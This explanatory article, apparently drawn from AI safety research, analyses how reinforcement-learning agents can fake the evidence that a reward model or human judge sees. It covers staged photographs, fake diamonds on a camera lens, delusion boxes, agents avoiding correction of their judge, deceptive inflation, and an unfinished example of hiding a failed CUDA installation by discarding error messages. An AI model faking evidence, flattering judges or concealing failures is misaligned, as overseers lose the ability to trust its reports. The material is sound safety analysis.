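# Observation tampering when a learned human model judges an agent's evidence

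## The agent, the judge and the evidence between them

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) acts and receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that behavior that earned high rewards becomes more frequent. Developers can also run several candidate agents and keep the one that earns the highest reward. Both methods fit the agent to whatever produces the reward.

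The judge is whatever produces the score, which can be a person, a program, or a model that imitates a person. The agent's action changes something in the world, but the judge rarely observes that outcome directly. Instead, it scores evidence of the outcome, such as camera images, log files, measurements and the agent's own account of its work. Designers care about the outcome, but the training algorithm receives only the score.

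Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) work with a current version of this chain in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. An agent builds a web app, a game or a design, and a language model plays the customer. At each turn, the simulated customer receives the conversation so far and evidence from the agent's workspace: the contents of text files, file metadata and summaries of tool errors. It then asks for changes or ends the session. It has to infer from this material whether the result is what the customer wanted. Zhou and colleagues warn that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work.

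### How a model learns to judge like a person

Asking a person to score every attempt is slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a model to predict the rest. The usual recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, starts from comparisons. A person looks at two answers and picks the better one. Developers then take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number r for any answer. A statistical model of preference, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into a probability:

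P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The trained r, called a reward model, can score answers that no person ever saw. *RENEW* (2026) gives the same formula for pairs of short stretches of behaviour, with a label of one half where the person has no preference.

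Newer reward models write a critique before giving a verdict, but *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) cites recent findings that an unreliable critique can accompany a correct verdict. For some tasks, developers drop the human model. According to *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025), the makers of DeepSeek-R1 used rules to reward correct mathematical answers, partly because they expected the model to exploit a learned judge. This works where a program can check the answer, but the survey notes that tasks without a reliable checker remain an open problem.

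A learned human model can also simulate a whole person. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict what human users say next in a conversation, then trained an agent by having it talk with a frozen copy of that model. The reward came from success at the task, so the simulated user influenced the conversation but did not judge the agent. The paper also compared simulated users with real ones. Even with no agent trying to exploit the difference, the same GPT-5.5 agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users and in 82.4% to 84.4% when off-the-shelf frontier models played the user.

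### Four ways to put a human in the loop

A *live human* judges the agent while it acts, so the agent can influence the human. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical personal assistant that optimises its user's reported satisfaction. Over time, the assistant may learn behaviour that makes the user easier to satisfy, for instance more inclined to give high ratings.

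A *fixed human model* removes that option. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the running example of a recommender that is rewarded for clicks, and so can gain by showing posts that stir up a user's emotions and make the next click easier to predict. The paper proposes instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, so that it gains nothing by changing the real user's opinions. This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, unaffected by earlier posts.

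It also matters that the model is fixed. In ordinary reward modelling, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) depicts it, people keep giving feedback on the agent's past behaviour and the model keeps learning from it. An agent that can influence those people can therefore influence the model one step later.

A *held-out human* is a real person whom the agent has had no chance to influence. Phan and colleagues mention a study by Suh and others that trained assistants against simulators and then validated them with 283 human participants. These participants were held out from training, but anyone who talks with an assistant before rating it can still be influenced by it. Uesato and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement, though as an impractical ideal. The agent sends a supervisor a text description of each proposed action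 and acts only after the supervisor has scored it. The action cannot corrupt its own score because the score comes first, but the supervisor still depends on the description.

A *counterfactual human* judges in a situation that rarely occurs. The essay *human in the counterfactual loop* proposes flipping a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. On heads, the system consults a person and gives them the relevant context. On tails, it predicts what that person would have said and acts on the prediction. The essay argues that if the predictor is strong, any failure comes either from the predictor or from a mistake that a human overseer would also have made. A mistake caused by misleading context would be of the second kind.

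Stuart Armstrong's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) applies a related trick to a question-answering system. The system earns reward only in rare episodes in which no person sees its answer and an automated system grades it. The reward is R′ = I·R, where R is the automated grade and I is 1 in those episodes and 0 in all others. The system therefore gains no reward by manipulating a reader, because its reward is zero whenever a person reads the answer. Armstrong's argument requires that the automated grader also resist manipulation.

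The fixed model, the held-out human and the counterfactual human are all isolated judges because the agent cannot change their scoring standards. They still need information from some source about what happened.

### Three ways to gain an undeserved score

An agent can get a better score than its work deserves by changing the judge, by changing the evidence, or by exploiting an error in the judge's standards while the evidence is accurate. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses examples to distinguish these.

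- **Changing the judge.** Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to rewrite its own score. Flattering or pressuring a live human belongs here too.
- **Changing the evidence.** A hypothetical self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. This is observation tampering: changing how the evidence relates to the facts that matter for the task, beyond the range the designers intended.
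- **Exploiting an error in the standards.** Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles. Turning in circles is an optimal way to do both. The sensors report its motion correctly, and the rule is simply a bad one.

These cases are easy to confuse. If a compliment in an agent's report makes a human manager more lenient, the agent has changed the judge. A frozen reward model doesn't change, so if it gives higher marks to reports with compliments, the agent has found an error in the model's standards. A false sentence in the same report is tampered evidence. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues count tampered evidence as a special case of gaming the reward, but the distinction is still useful because the problems need different fixes. Better training can correct a bad standard, but even a judge with perfect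 standards will give full marks to fake evidence of good work if it looks exactly like the real thing.

In an invented example, an agent has to clean a room and send its manager a photograph. The agent earns 10 points if the manager judges the room clean. It loses 4 points for cleaning the room, 2 for staging a photograph of a clean room, and 1 for flattering the manager. A flattered manager judges the room clean whatever the photograph shows.

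| Plan | Cost | Net with the manager | Net with a fixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Flatter the manager | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Stage the photograph | 2 | 8 | 8 |

When the manager is the judge, flattery is the best plan. If the judge is instead a fixed model that flattery cannot influence, flattery wastes a point and staging becomes the best plan. Cleaning is not the best plan under either judge.

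Raising the prize does not help as long as the fake always works. At 100 points, cleaning nets 96 and staging 98, the same gap of 2. Detection does help. If the judge rejects a staged photograph with probability p and always accepts a genuine one, staging for the 10-point prize is worth 10(1 − p) − 2 on average, which is less than the 6 from cleaning once p exceeds 0.2. With the 100-point prize, the threshold falls to 0.02 because a failed fake forfeits more. If the model passed every room with a clear floor, the agent could also win without faking anything, by tidying the floor and sending a genuine photograph with a filthy sink in plain view.

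### Reading a causal influence diagram

Listing plans and costs works for one room. To analyse a general design, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of a decision problem that helps them work out what an agent could gain by influencing each part. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for utilities (what the agent maximises, here its reward), and circles for chance events (everything else). An arrow into a circle or a diamond represents causal influence. An arrow into a square, usually dotted or dashed, is an information link, which shows what the agent knows when it decides.

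Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of an AI weather reporter. In their diagram, three circles represent measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and information links run from them to a square for the agent's choice of answer. A diamond shape represents the training reward. Another circle, sunshine, has arrows to the measurements but none to the reward. The developers have no instrument that records sunshine, so it is a latent variable for them, and their feedback cannot depend on it directly. A real diamond in a vault would also be latent for owners who can check on it only by camera.

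The diagrams help identify an agent's possible instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. Influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. A path is directed if all its arrows point the same way. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives A ← B → C as an example of a path that is not directed.

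X qualifies only if the decision can affect X and X can affect the outcome the agent wants. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. Attendance qualifies because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects results. Student illness also affects results, through attendance, but it doesn't qualify because the lecturer's decision has no influence on who falls ill. In the case of the repaired recommender, the user's opinions don't qualify because they no longer affect the reward, even though the recommender's posts can still change them.

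In the invented example, three directed paths run from the decision to the score. The first goes through the state of the room and then the photograph, the second through the photograph alone, and the third through the manager's goodwill. Installing the fixed model deletes the arrow from goodwill to score, which rules out an instrumental goal to win the manager over, but the photograph is still on a directed path from the decision to the score.

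That does not prove that the agent will fake it. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but the actual probabilities may ignore the connection. This is why Everitt, Hutter and colleagues write that a diagram can establish only the absence of instrumental goals, "never their presence". If the judge awarded 10 points to every picture, the arrow from photograph to score could remain in the drawing, but the agent would gain nothing from a better picture. The drawing is also the same whether staging lowers the agent's payoff by 2 or 5, and at 5 the agent does better to clean. *Agent Incentives* contains an "if and only if" theorem about directed paths, in which the "if" half means only that some set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces the incentive; the actual numbers may not. For the same reason, the diagrams cannot rank incentives by strength.

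Even the "absence" result depends on how the diagram is drawn. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that whoever draws it decides which variables to merge. If the room and its photograph are merged into a single circle, "state of the room", the diagram no longer shows the staging route, though the agent can still take it. The researchers also call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because after training the agent often receives no reward at all. It still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training, which is enough for the analysis to predict its behaviour. The diagram doesn't show whether a given agent is capable of tampering.

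### The delusion box

The worry that an agent might prefer false evidence to real success predates these diagrams. The reference page *Delusion Box* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an early version, in which AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement-learning agent, would find ways to control the channel that delivers its reward. Ring and Orseau gave the problem its standard form in 2011.

Ring and Orseau divide the agent's environment into two parts. An inner environment produces an observation o, which passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The box applies a function d, so the agent receives d(o) instead of o. At first d changes nothing, but the agent writes the program for d as part of every action, so it can choose what it will see. They ask which kinds of ideal agent would use the box. Their answers are arguments more than full proofs, and they concern agents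 with unlimited computing power.

A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. It doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If P is the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ is the reward it would expect without using the box, the agent switches to the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is one half, that threshold is two thirds. An agent whose utility comes from predicting its inputs also uses the box, to make those inputs predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use, because it learns little from a box it has programmed itself.

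The fourth agent, the goal-seeker, comes closest to the case of an isolated judge. A fixed test checks the history of observations to determine whether the goal has been achieved. In this setting the agent cannot rewrite the test, and there is no human judge to flatter. It still uses the box, because the test takes observations as its input and the agent can write those. Utility halves with every step of delay, so a short fake can have higher expected utility than a long real task even when the fake is unlikely to work. If a fake takes 3 steps and the real task takes 10, the agent uses the box once it puts the probability that the box will work above 1 in 128. It then can't see its real environment, because the invented observations replace the real ones.

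## Why isolating the judge leaves a reason to fake the evidence

The delusion box gives an agent complete control over its observations. Most agents have much less control. One might be able to edit a log file, or move a camera but not rewire it. Even an honest agent affects what the sensors record, so a definition of tampering has to separate harmless effects from the rest.

In their 2021 analysis of reward tampering, which contains the GPS example, Everitt and colleagues use the designers' intended range to separate tampering from ordinary changes to the observation. A robot that carries the camera changes the view whenever it turns its head, but that change stays within the range. The paper calls observation tampering RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function, the program that turns an observation into a reward. Here the reward function is the judge and its input is the evidence.

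The paper turns the relationship between the evidence and the task-relevant facts into a variable. At time t the judge receives the observation

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world, including task-relevant features such as where the diamonds are. The observation function Θᴼₜ describes how those features currently show up in the observation. Tampering means acting so that Θᴼₜ leaves its intended range.

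The definition refers to task-relevant features because a working camera can still produce a misleading image. If the agent holds a picture of a diamond in front of the lens, the camera still records what is in front of it. The image relates to the complete state of the world just as before, but its relation to the diamond has changed. Everitt and colleagues offer a loose test, which is to ask how the observation would have differed if someone had altered the task-relevant feature a moment earlier. Taking the diamond away would normally remove it from the image, but with the picture in place, the image stays the same. Similarly, if a coding agent types "all tests passed" into a log by hand, the file system and the log viewer still work, but the log would read the same whether or not the code worked.

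Some cases are unclear because they depend on what the designers intended. If an agent pushes rubbish behind a sofa, it hasn't touched the camera, and the image still changes with anything in view. But the image no longer changes with the total amount of rubbish in the room. Whether that counts as tampering depends on whether the designers meant to allow for hidden corners.

In the causal influence diagram, doing the task raises the reward along the path action → state → observation → reward. Tampering raises it along the path action → observation function → observation → reward. Both paths end with the arrow from observation to reward, so a designer who deletes that arrow to block tampering also removes the agent's reward for doing the task.

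### Fake diamonds on the lens

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid in which an agent should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees four tiles, up and to the right of it. The judge uses the same view and gives reward according to the number of diamonds in the latest image of the goal area. A special tile adds one fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it. The fake diamonds keep their positions in the view as the agent moves, and trying to add a fifth clears them all.

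Delivering the real diamond takes two moves, one up and one to the right, but the plan with the highest reward is to tape on four fakes and then walk to the goal area. As a rough example, suppose the judge gives one point per visible diamond per step, the taping and the walk take 12 moves in total, and all four visible tiles then lie in the goal area.

| Plan | Reward after 10 steps | Reward after 50 steps | Real diamonds delivered |
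|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond to the goal | 9 | 49 | 1 |
| Tape on four fakes and walk to the goal | 0 | 156 | 0 |

On these numbers, faking becomes more rewarding at the fifteenth step. The judge counts the diamonds in each image accurately and would be right to give four points for four real ones, so it is not making a mistake that better training could correct.

### What protecting the judge removes

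The same paper describes several designs that stop an agent from gaining by changing its judge. It compares them on a second version of the grid, where the observations are accurate but the judge can change. At first the judge mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits a user, the user corrects the judge. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. It exploits the path action → later judge → reward.

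*Current-reward-function optimisation* goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite any of their own code. The agent evaluates possible futures with the judge it has now. If Θᴿₖ is the judge at the present time k, the agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θᴿₖ) over future times t. A plan does not score higher for producing a judge that gives higher rewards, because the present judge scores the plan and the agent's next action comes too late to affect that judge.

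Another path can remain through the agent's own future behaviour: action → later judge → later action → later state → reward. An agent that accounts for this path protects its current judge from correction, so in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A second variant removes this path by planning as if the present judge would guide all its future actions. It neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. This guarantee requires that the judge has no direct effect on the world and that rewards depend on the state.

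The design is useful even when the human model is frozen, because an agent with the right access could still edit the model's file. In the room-cleaning example, editing the model would earn the agent nothing, because the unedited model would score the predicted photograph of a dirty room and give it 0. But the unedited model would give 10 to a predicted photograph of a staged room.

In concept, *direct learning* has no separate judge. The agent tries to maximise the reward the user really intends, which it never observes, and treats what the user says and does as data about that intention. Under the paper's assumptions, its only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user goes to them as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. Even so, an agent that wants more information might forcibly interrogate the user. The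 designers also have to specify how the data relate to the user's intentions, and the agent can't check that rule against experience because it never observes those intentions.

An agent that could calculate the intended reward from the true state would gain nothing by putting a picture over its camera lens, because the user wants diamonds. But an agent with only a camera cannot observe the true state directly. If its designers instead define the task in terms of images, the agent can learn exactly which images the user prefers and fake them. The rule about the data can also fail if it assumes that users see the true state, because the agent will then take a user's approval of a faked scene as a sign that the user wanted the real state behind it.

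With *counterfactual reward functions*, the agent works out what the judge would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It then uses that judge to score what it really does. Its real actions cannot affect this judge, so the path action → later judge → reward disappears. One drawback is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it in the harmless history. The method also protects only the judge's standards, not the evidence. The room to be judged exists only in the real history, so the evidence about it has to come from there too, and the agent has had access to the camera.

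All three designs compute the reward from the true state S. If the reward is computed from the observation O instead, the path through the observation function returns, and protecting the judge does not remove it. Everitt and colleagues therefore treat evidence as a separate problem, and propose addressing it with rewards based on the agent's beliefs or its full history.

According to the paper, designers would find it harder to protect the camera in the same way, by scoring every future with the present observation function. A reward function is a program, so anyone can copy it and run it on any input. The observation function's input is a state of the world, which no file contains. To use today's observation function, the agent would have to work out what an untampered camera would have shown in a future where the agent had tampered with the camera. That requires an accurate account of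 the hidden state, which is what the judge was missing.

### An evaluator from outside the world

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) propose another way to protect the judge. They mainly discuss how to get a predictive model to report facts that it represents internally but that no camera shows. In an appendix, they consider an AI that carries out plans too long and complicated for the people it serves to follow. It seems natural to choose between these plans by predicting how happy people will be with the results, but manipulating them into being happy might be much easier than, say, making money for them in a competitive economy.

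The report's remedy is to separate the person who evaluates a possible future from the people who live in it. Someone in one possible future evaluates another by asking the AI what it predicts will happen there. The AI gains nothing by making the people in the evaluated future easy to satisfy, because they don't give the score. The report calls this a special case of decoupled reinforcement learning. Uesato and colleagues describe another case, in which a supervisor scores a description of an action before the agent takes it.

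The evaluator cannot observe the future being judged and relies on the AI's answers about it. Suppose the AI predicts that a persuasion campaign will leave everyone there delighted. If it says so, the evaluator can reject the plan. If it says instead that people are delighted because their businesses did well, even an unmanipulated evaluator with excellent judgment will approve the plan. The proposal stops the AI from winning approval by manipulating the inhabitants' opinions, but the AI can still do so by lying to the evaluator.

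Christiano and colleagues make their plan conditional on solving this, and assume an AI that answers questions about its predictions honestly. They list what an evaluator would need to know when a recording seems to show happy people:

- The data may not come from the camera at all.
- The camera's light sensors may have failed.
- The camera may be pointing at a moving picture.
- The figures in front of it may be machines built to look human.
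- They may be real people whom someone has trained to act happy.
- They may be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

Securing the cable and the camera helps with the first two. The rest would fool a perfect camera.

The evaluator might also have been influenced earlier. In the same appendix, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer can look back over those years and see nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing the viewer with the people they would have become after watching other advertisements, almost all of whom would think the paperclips a bad idea. That could reveal manipulation without anyone understanding how it worked. But the comparison uses the AI's predictions of those other versions, so it also depends on the AI answering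 honestly.

### When the agent needs the same evidence

In the diamond grid, the agent and the judge see the same observations. If the agent covers its lens with fake diamonds, it can't see the tiles behind them, which is a problem if it still needs to navigate. In the diagram, this is a path from the observation to the agent's next action and then to a later reward. Everitt and colleagues conclude that sharing observations weakens the agent's reason to tamper.

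How much the incentive to fake evidence weakens depends on how much the agent would lose by being unable to see. In the worked numbers, the agent gets four points a step from the fakes and one from the real diamond, so it would have to lose more than three points a step from blindness for honesty to be the better plan. An agent that has already reached the goal area and plans to stay there loses nothing by being blind. In Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the test of success also uses the agent's own observations, and the goal-seeker still cuts itself off from the world.

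When the agent and the judge have separate feeds, the agent can tamper with the judge's camera and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues note that this strengthens the net incentive to tamper. Separate feeds are also common. In Zhou and colleagues' setup, the agent works directly in its workspace, while the simulated customer sees only selected evidence from it. The agent could put a false statement in a file that the customer reads and still work from the rest of the workspace.

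### The argument, premise by premise

The case that an agent will fake evidence for an isolated judge rests on five premises:

1. The verdict depends on the world only through the evidence.
2. The agent can alter the evidence without producing the outcome it is supposed to show.
3. The judge accepts the altered evidence.
4. Faking costs the agent less than doing the task.
5. Training finds the fake and reinforces it.

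**The verdict depends on the world only through the evidence.** If J is the judge and E(w) is the evidence that world w produces, the score is J(E(w)), so any judge gives the same score to two worlds that produce the same evidence. This is harmless when the evidence is itself what matters. A program that checks a mathematical proof reads the whole proof, so there is no separate outcome for a fake to misrepresent. Most work in the physical world has an outcome beyond the evidence, and so does software that has to keep working after the agent hands it over. Even a manager who walks into the room relies on what she can see and smell, though fooling her in person is harder than faking a photograph.

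Whether an agent can alter the evidence depends on which actions are available to it. A chess program that can only choose legal moves cannot edit the scoreboard. An agent that writes a report on its own work can alter part of the evidence by typing a sentence. Restricting access helps, but an agent can still put a picture in front of a camera's lens without access to the camera's hardware or software. Everitt and colleagues discuss isolating or encrypting the reward process, and do not expect such defences to hold indefinitely as agents become more capable.

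**The judge accepts the altered evidence.** A judge can remove the reason to fake evidence by rejecting enough flawed fakes. In the room-cleaning example, staging stopped being worthwhile once the judge rejected more than 20% of staged photographs. Three independent checks that each catch 10% of fakes would together catch about 27%, which is enough. This only works if the checks fail independently, and a well-staged room can fool three cameras as easily as one. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to set up many sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat them all.

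Faking evidence can take less effort than doing the work, but not always. As Christiano and colleagues observe, a moving picture held before a camera could show almost anything, so it will look like ordinary life only if someone works hard to make it look that way. For a small job, that may take more effort than the job itself. If wiping a table takes 1 point of effort and staging a photograph of it takes 2, the agent does better to wipe the table. Cleaning ten rooms at 4 points each takes 40, but if the manager still asks for only one photograph, faking it still takes 2. The effort of doing the work grows with the task, while the effort of faking it grows with the amount of detail the judge asks for. If the task is impossible, a fake may be the only way to earn the reward.

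Designers can influence all of these conditions by choosing the task, the agent's permissions and the evidence they demand. Isolating the judge doesn't change the conditions, except that a held-out human may be harder or easier to fool than a model. The premise about training needs more support, because an incentive has no effect on an agent that never discovers it.

### Would an agent look for the fake?

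Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with the evidence even if it could not influence the judge. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that correctly reports how good the world is by displaying a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward. The box is as isolated as a judge can be, since it is always right and nobody can sway it, but the agent still depends on the camera to learn the number.

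As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number in the camera image. If a sheet of paper with a different number then covers the lens's view of the box, the reward equals the number on the paper. This shows that the second hypothesis is correct, and from then on the agent has reason to control the image.

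The longer the agent expects to benefit from the test, the more the test is worth. Suppose the box reads 0.6 and the agent assigns probability p to the camera hypothesis. A sheet showing 1 would raise the reward by 0.4 per step if that hypothesis is right and change nothing if it is wrong. With n steps left, a test that loses the agent c points is worth running when 0.4 × p × n is greater than c. If the test loses 1 point and 1,000 steps remain, any p above 0.25% is enough. If 5 steps remain, p has to exceed 50%.

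Cohen goes through the assumptions in Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The agent has to form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. It must plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes seeing the value of a test that is easy to run, and such a test has to be available. It must not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis. The paper's much larger conclusion, that such an agent would endanger humanity by seizing resources to protect its camera, also assumes that the agent could gain that much power and that it would beat less capable opponents. Someone can reject those two further assumptions and still accept that the agent would hold up the piece of paper.

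Cohen has designed an agent that violates the planning assumption, and he expects the bias assumption to fail for a chess program. "I get reward for winning at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game, so a rational agent would not bother to test the second, and it would struggle to design a test using pawn moves. But the camera hypothesis adds little complexity for an agent whose job already requires it to understand computers and cameras.

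One of the interviewers suggests teaching the agent the difference by holding up paper during training and signalling that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that if the signal is a button press, a slightly longer hypothesis still fits: reward equals the number in the image unless someone presses the button. He thinks enough moves like this might make the camera hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to investigate whether they would.

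### The objection that trained agents need not pursue reward

The argument so far describes an agent that wants reward and reasons about where it comes from. An objection discussed in the interview comes from Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* and a follow-up to it. Reward determines which behaviour the algorithm strengthens during training, but the agent need not know or care about reward. The interviewer compares this to taking ten dogs from a litter and breeding from whichever does best at a task. After many generations, the dogs are very good at the task, but none of them knows about the selection process.

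Cohen's main reply concerns agents that have to learn new goals. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as information about its goal. The agent could interfere with any such observation. A personal assistant might learn to aim for hearing "perfect, that's great", and it could then gain by controlling what its microphone picks up. Cohen also doubts that a system could obtain reward far better than any person without in some sense trying to.

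The interviewer raises human evolution as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only with real lives, so it has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world can test a policy in imagined situations, including ones where a shortcut that used to work fails.

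These replies are more convincing for an agent that keeps learning its goals from feedback while it works than for one that developers train, freeze and deploy without a reward signal. A frozen agent may have learned to care about clean rooms, photographs of clean rooms, or something else that went along with both in training. Cohen expects frozen agents to be of limited use in some settings, but that is a prediction about which systems people will build and doesn't settle what such an agent has learned.

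The objection does less to weaken the claim that training reinforces fakes the agent happens to produce. A breeder who judges dogs by video, and breeds from one that only appears to do the trick, will get more dogs like it, whatever the dogs want. Suppose a cleaning agent gets its 10 points in 60% of attempts when it really cleans, because the job is hard, and in 80% when it stages the photograph, so the average rewards are 6 and 8. A simplified training rule, which makes no reference to the agent's beliefs or desires, might multiply the odds of each plan by e^(0.5 × average reward) in every round. The odds of staging relative to cleaning would then grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, per round. An agent that started out staging the photograph once in a thousand attempts would be doing so more than half the time after seven rounds.

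But the starting rate cannot be zero, because training can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs. If the agent fakes evidence in one attempt in a thousand, the chance of at least one fake is about 63% over a thousand attempts and 95% over three thousand. A fake that needs twenty unusual steps in the right order might never occur by chance, in which case it matters whether the agent can work out the steps itself. Everitt and colleagues leave open how much causal reasoning that would take. Their analysis covers agents that learn while acting in the environment that produces their rewards. They expect many of the results to carry over in some form to training on previously collected data, but don't work out how.

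## What a human model learns when the human sees only part of the outcome

A fake can earn almost full marks without completely convincing anyone. A manager who receives a photograph of a clean room may think there is a 95% chance that the room is clean and a 5% chance that someone staged the picture. If a clean room is worth 10 points to her and a dirty one is worth nothing, she values the photograph at 9.5. A learned human model that predicts her scores perfectly also gives 9.5, whether the agent cleaned the room or staged the picture. The fake can get this score even if her 95% is a sensible estimate.

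Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop this into a theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which an agent trains against a reward model learned from people's comparisons. They assume that the agent sees the full state of the world while the human sees only evidence of it. Earlier theory assumed that people see everything that happens.

Let s be the complete sequence of events in one attempt, and O(s) the evidence that those events produce. The return G(s) is the total reward the human would give if she knew everything. Since she doesn't, she forms a belief B(s | o), the probability that events s lie behind evidence o. To her, the evidence is worth the average return under that belief:

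V(o) = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all sequences s

When she compares two pieces of evidence, she prefers o to o′ with probability

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V(o) − V(o′))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with believed returns as the scores. The number β describes how reliably she picks the option she believes is better.

Standard training works backwards from her choices. If β is 1 and she prefers one log file to another 73% of the time, the algorithm infers that their returns differ by 1. It then credits this difference to the events behind the logs, as if she had seen them. With unlimited comparisons, and up to a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best, the algorithm recovers the observed return:

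G_obs(s) = V(O(s))

More comparisons bring the model closer to G_obs, which measures how good the events look, and do nothing to bring it closer to G.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The designers want a policy with a high average return, and the agent's training selects one with a high average observed return:

J(π) = average of G(s) over the sequences that π produces

J_obs(π) = average of G_obs(s) over the same sequences

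J is the paper's symbol for an average return, not for a judge. The result assumes deterministic observations, so the same events always produce the same evidence. Different events, such as cleaning and staging, can still produce identical evidence. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to direct preference optimization, which trains the agent on human comparisons without a separate reward model, so removing the learned human model doesn't remove the problem.

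### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The human can err in two directions. She overestimates a sequence of events by max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)) and underestimates it by max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Let Over(π) and Under(π) be the averages of these errors for a policy. Lang and colleagues use them to define two kinds of bad behaviour, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if the human overestimates it more than the reference and it also looks better, so Over(π) and J_obs(π) are both higher.
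- A policy shows *overjustification* if the human underestimates it less than the reference but it is really worse, so Under(π) and J(π) are both lower.

The staged photograph is an example of deceptive inflation. Overjustification is less obvious because it makes the human's beliefs more accurate. In the paper's example, a PhD student meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in fifteen minutes but spends the whole hour on it. The advisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps, and the research suffers.

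The main theorem concerns cases where training selects a policy π′ that is not truly optimal. If observations are deterministic and the best policy π* doesn't have the highest J_obs, then π′ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof takes a few lines. For every sequence of events, the overestimate minus the underestimate equals G_obs(s) − G(s), because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging gives

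Over(π) − Under(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The right-hand side is the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is. The selected policy looks better than π* but is worse, so its gap is larger, which requires a higher Over, a lower Under, or both. Deceptive inflation is a higher Over in a policy that looks better, and overjustification is a lower Under in a policy that is worse.

Neither definition involves intentions, so an agent can show deceptive inflation without representing the human's beliefs, as long as training has selected it for looking good. The human may also underrate the policy that training selects. Suppose action a is worth 10 but leaves the same evidence as action b, worth −20, while action c is worth 5 and leaves the same evidence as action d, worth 4. If the human thinks each action is equally likely, they value a at −5 and c at 4.5. Training then selects c, even though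 a is better. A designer who audited only for overrated work would miss this error, because c is worth more than the human thinks.

The agent can even hide bad luck. In another of the paper's examples, it sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. Moving to a good state would earn it extra reward but reveal the bad start, so it gives up the reward to keep the human unsure of its starting state.

### Hiding a failed installation

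In the paper's central example, a software assistant installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on the card. The judge sees only a log, where a normal installation command records both success and failure. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that a successful installation still appears in the log but a failed one is not recorded.

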